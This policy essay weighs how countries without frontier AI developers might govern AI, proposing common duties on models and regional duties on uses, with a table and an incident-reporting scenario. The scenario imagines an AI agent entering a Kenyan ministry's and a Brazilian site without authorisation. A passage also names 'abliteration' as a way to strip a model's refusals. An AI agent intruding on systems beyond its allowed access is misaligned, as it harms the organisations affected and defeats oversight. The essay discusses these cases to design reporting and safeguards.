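Anton Leicht (2026) thinks that countries without a frontier developer should mostly stop trying to constrain the companies that train the models and should instead govern how organisations use AI. According to Schwab and colleagues, he says that efforts to constrain developers were always marginal and have become counterproductive. The EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. No international agreement can bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Rules that reach beyond a country's borders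 worked in the past partly because few politicians paid attention to them, and that has changed. He warns that these countries could end up on a "permanent periphery", where they absorb AI's disruption but get few of its gains.

Events in September 2026 support parts of this. Trump rejected international controls, and Britain lost access to new American models until the White House changed its mind. But the EU's delays are poor evidence for Leicht's conclusion, because the duties the Omnibus postponed are largely the kind of rule he recommends, while those on model developers went ahead. The real test will be whether the Commission can fine an American developer or restrict its model without backing down.

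Leicht's advice also leaves a gap, because rules on how AI is used would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Schwab and colleagues suggest a middle course. They accept that countries without frontier developers cannot write treaties that bind those developers, but say these countries can build the practical systems around international agreements and close gaps in their own laws before the world agrees on which AI abilities to prohibit.

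### Common duties on models, regional duties on uses

A layered framework would combine these arguments. Etemad cites research that proposes a "constitutional core" of shared technical standards and measurement methods, with a "local overlay" of rules that suit each jurisdiction. His example of an overlay is from schools in the Gulf states, where researchers adapted a UNESCO AI assessment tool to the Arabic language, Islamic educational values and the local curriculum. A global body could not have written those criteria, and they do not affect whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

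After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchange between countries on risk assessment but said they could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews.

Most of the duties in national laws can be sorted this way, though several need both layers:

| Duty | Common layer | Regional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for severe risks | Methods and format of results | Extra tests for local threats |
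| Security and shutdown | Minimum controls | – |
| Incident reports | One form, sent to every affected country | Penalties and help for victims |
| AI labels | Format of the hidden mark | Wording of the visible label; which content needs one |
| Safety in different languages | Method for comparing results | Choice of languages; judges who speak them |
| High-risk uses | Documents for business customers | Which uses count; audits |
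| Redress | – | Complaints, courts and compensation |

Suppose an American developer discovers that one of its AI agents has entered a Kenyan ministry's website. Today no Kenyan rule specific to AI requires the company to tell anyone. Under the layered design, the company would fill in one form stating which model was involved, what the agent did, whether it had been stopped, which countries were affected, and whether the company knew of similar cases. A shared contact point would send the form to Kenya, whose officials would warn the ministry and decide what Kenyan law requires. If the agent had also entered a Brazilian site, Brazil would receive the same form.

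Governments could adopt the form before they agree on what counts as a serious incident, since one form can serve several thresholds and deadlines. The Paris Call's repository could do the same for tests. Schwab and colleagues cite Hodes (2026), who expects such "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared assessments and then market expectations that work much like regulation.

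### Where the split breaks down

Language requirements cannot be confined to the regional layer, because they can require changes to the model itself. If Nigeria requires a model to refuse dangerous requests in Yoruba, the developer may have to retrain it. Nigeria could not easily enforce that requirement alone. A common rule would need a list of languages, which developers would want to keep short. A list based on the number of speakers would cover Swahili and Bengali but not hundreds of smaller languages.

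People seeking redress would depend on the common layer for evidence. If a patient in Nairobi sues over an AI system's wrong diagnosis, the explanation may be in the developer's test records in California. The common duties would have to include answering questions from regulators and courts in other countries. Developers would probably resist this more than they would resist a reporting form, because the records could be used against them in many courts.

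Open models weaken both layers. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot shut it down, so the Paris Call limits its shutdown pledge to operations within the developer's control. The signatories also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests, but do not say who should prevent it. The common layer can still require tests before release. After that, protection depends on regional rules about use, including in countries with few inspectors.

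A company that adapts someone else's model does not fit clearly into one layer of the framework. The common duties meant for frontier developers would overwhelm a Kenyan start-up that has slightly changed an open model by retraining it on crop data. But retraining can remove safeguards, so exempting everyone who adapts a model would create a loophole. The threshold for the common duties would have to depend on how much a company has changed the model, or on whether the model's dangerous abilities have increased.

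Governments also disagree about what safety means. China's tests for chatbots, for example, include political content. If the common form listed "harmful content" without defining it, one government could report a terrorist's manual and another could report satire of its leader. A narrower list (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and physical harm) would avoid much of this inconsistency, but would leave political speech and most discrimination to regional law.

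Some test results are too dangerous to publish, and the Paris Call's signatories promise to share only non-sensitive ones. The details of how a model helped design a weapon would stay with a few governments and companies. Other countries would have to accept a summary from testers they did not choose, unless their own experts could join the teams. Even a close ally with a well-staffed institute can lose access, as Britain did in September.

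Above all, somebody has to enforce the common duties. The United States and China could do this most easily because they host most frontier developers, but neither signed the Paris Call. Without them, other governments can make compliance a condition of selling in their markets, which is a much more serious threat from the EU than from Kenya. Smaller countries could accept the common form under their own law and refuse public contracts to companies that do not file it. That would still not affect a developer that sells nothing there, even if its agents were found on a government server.
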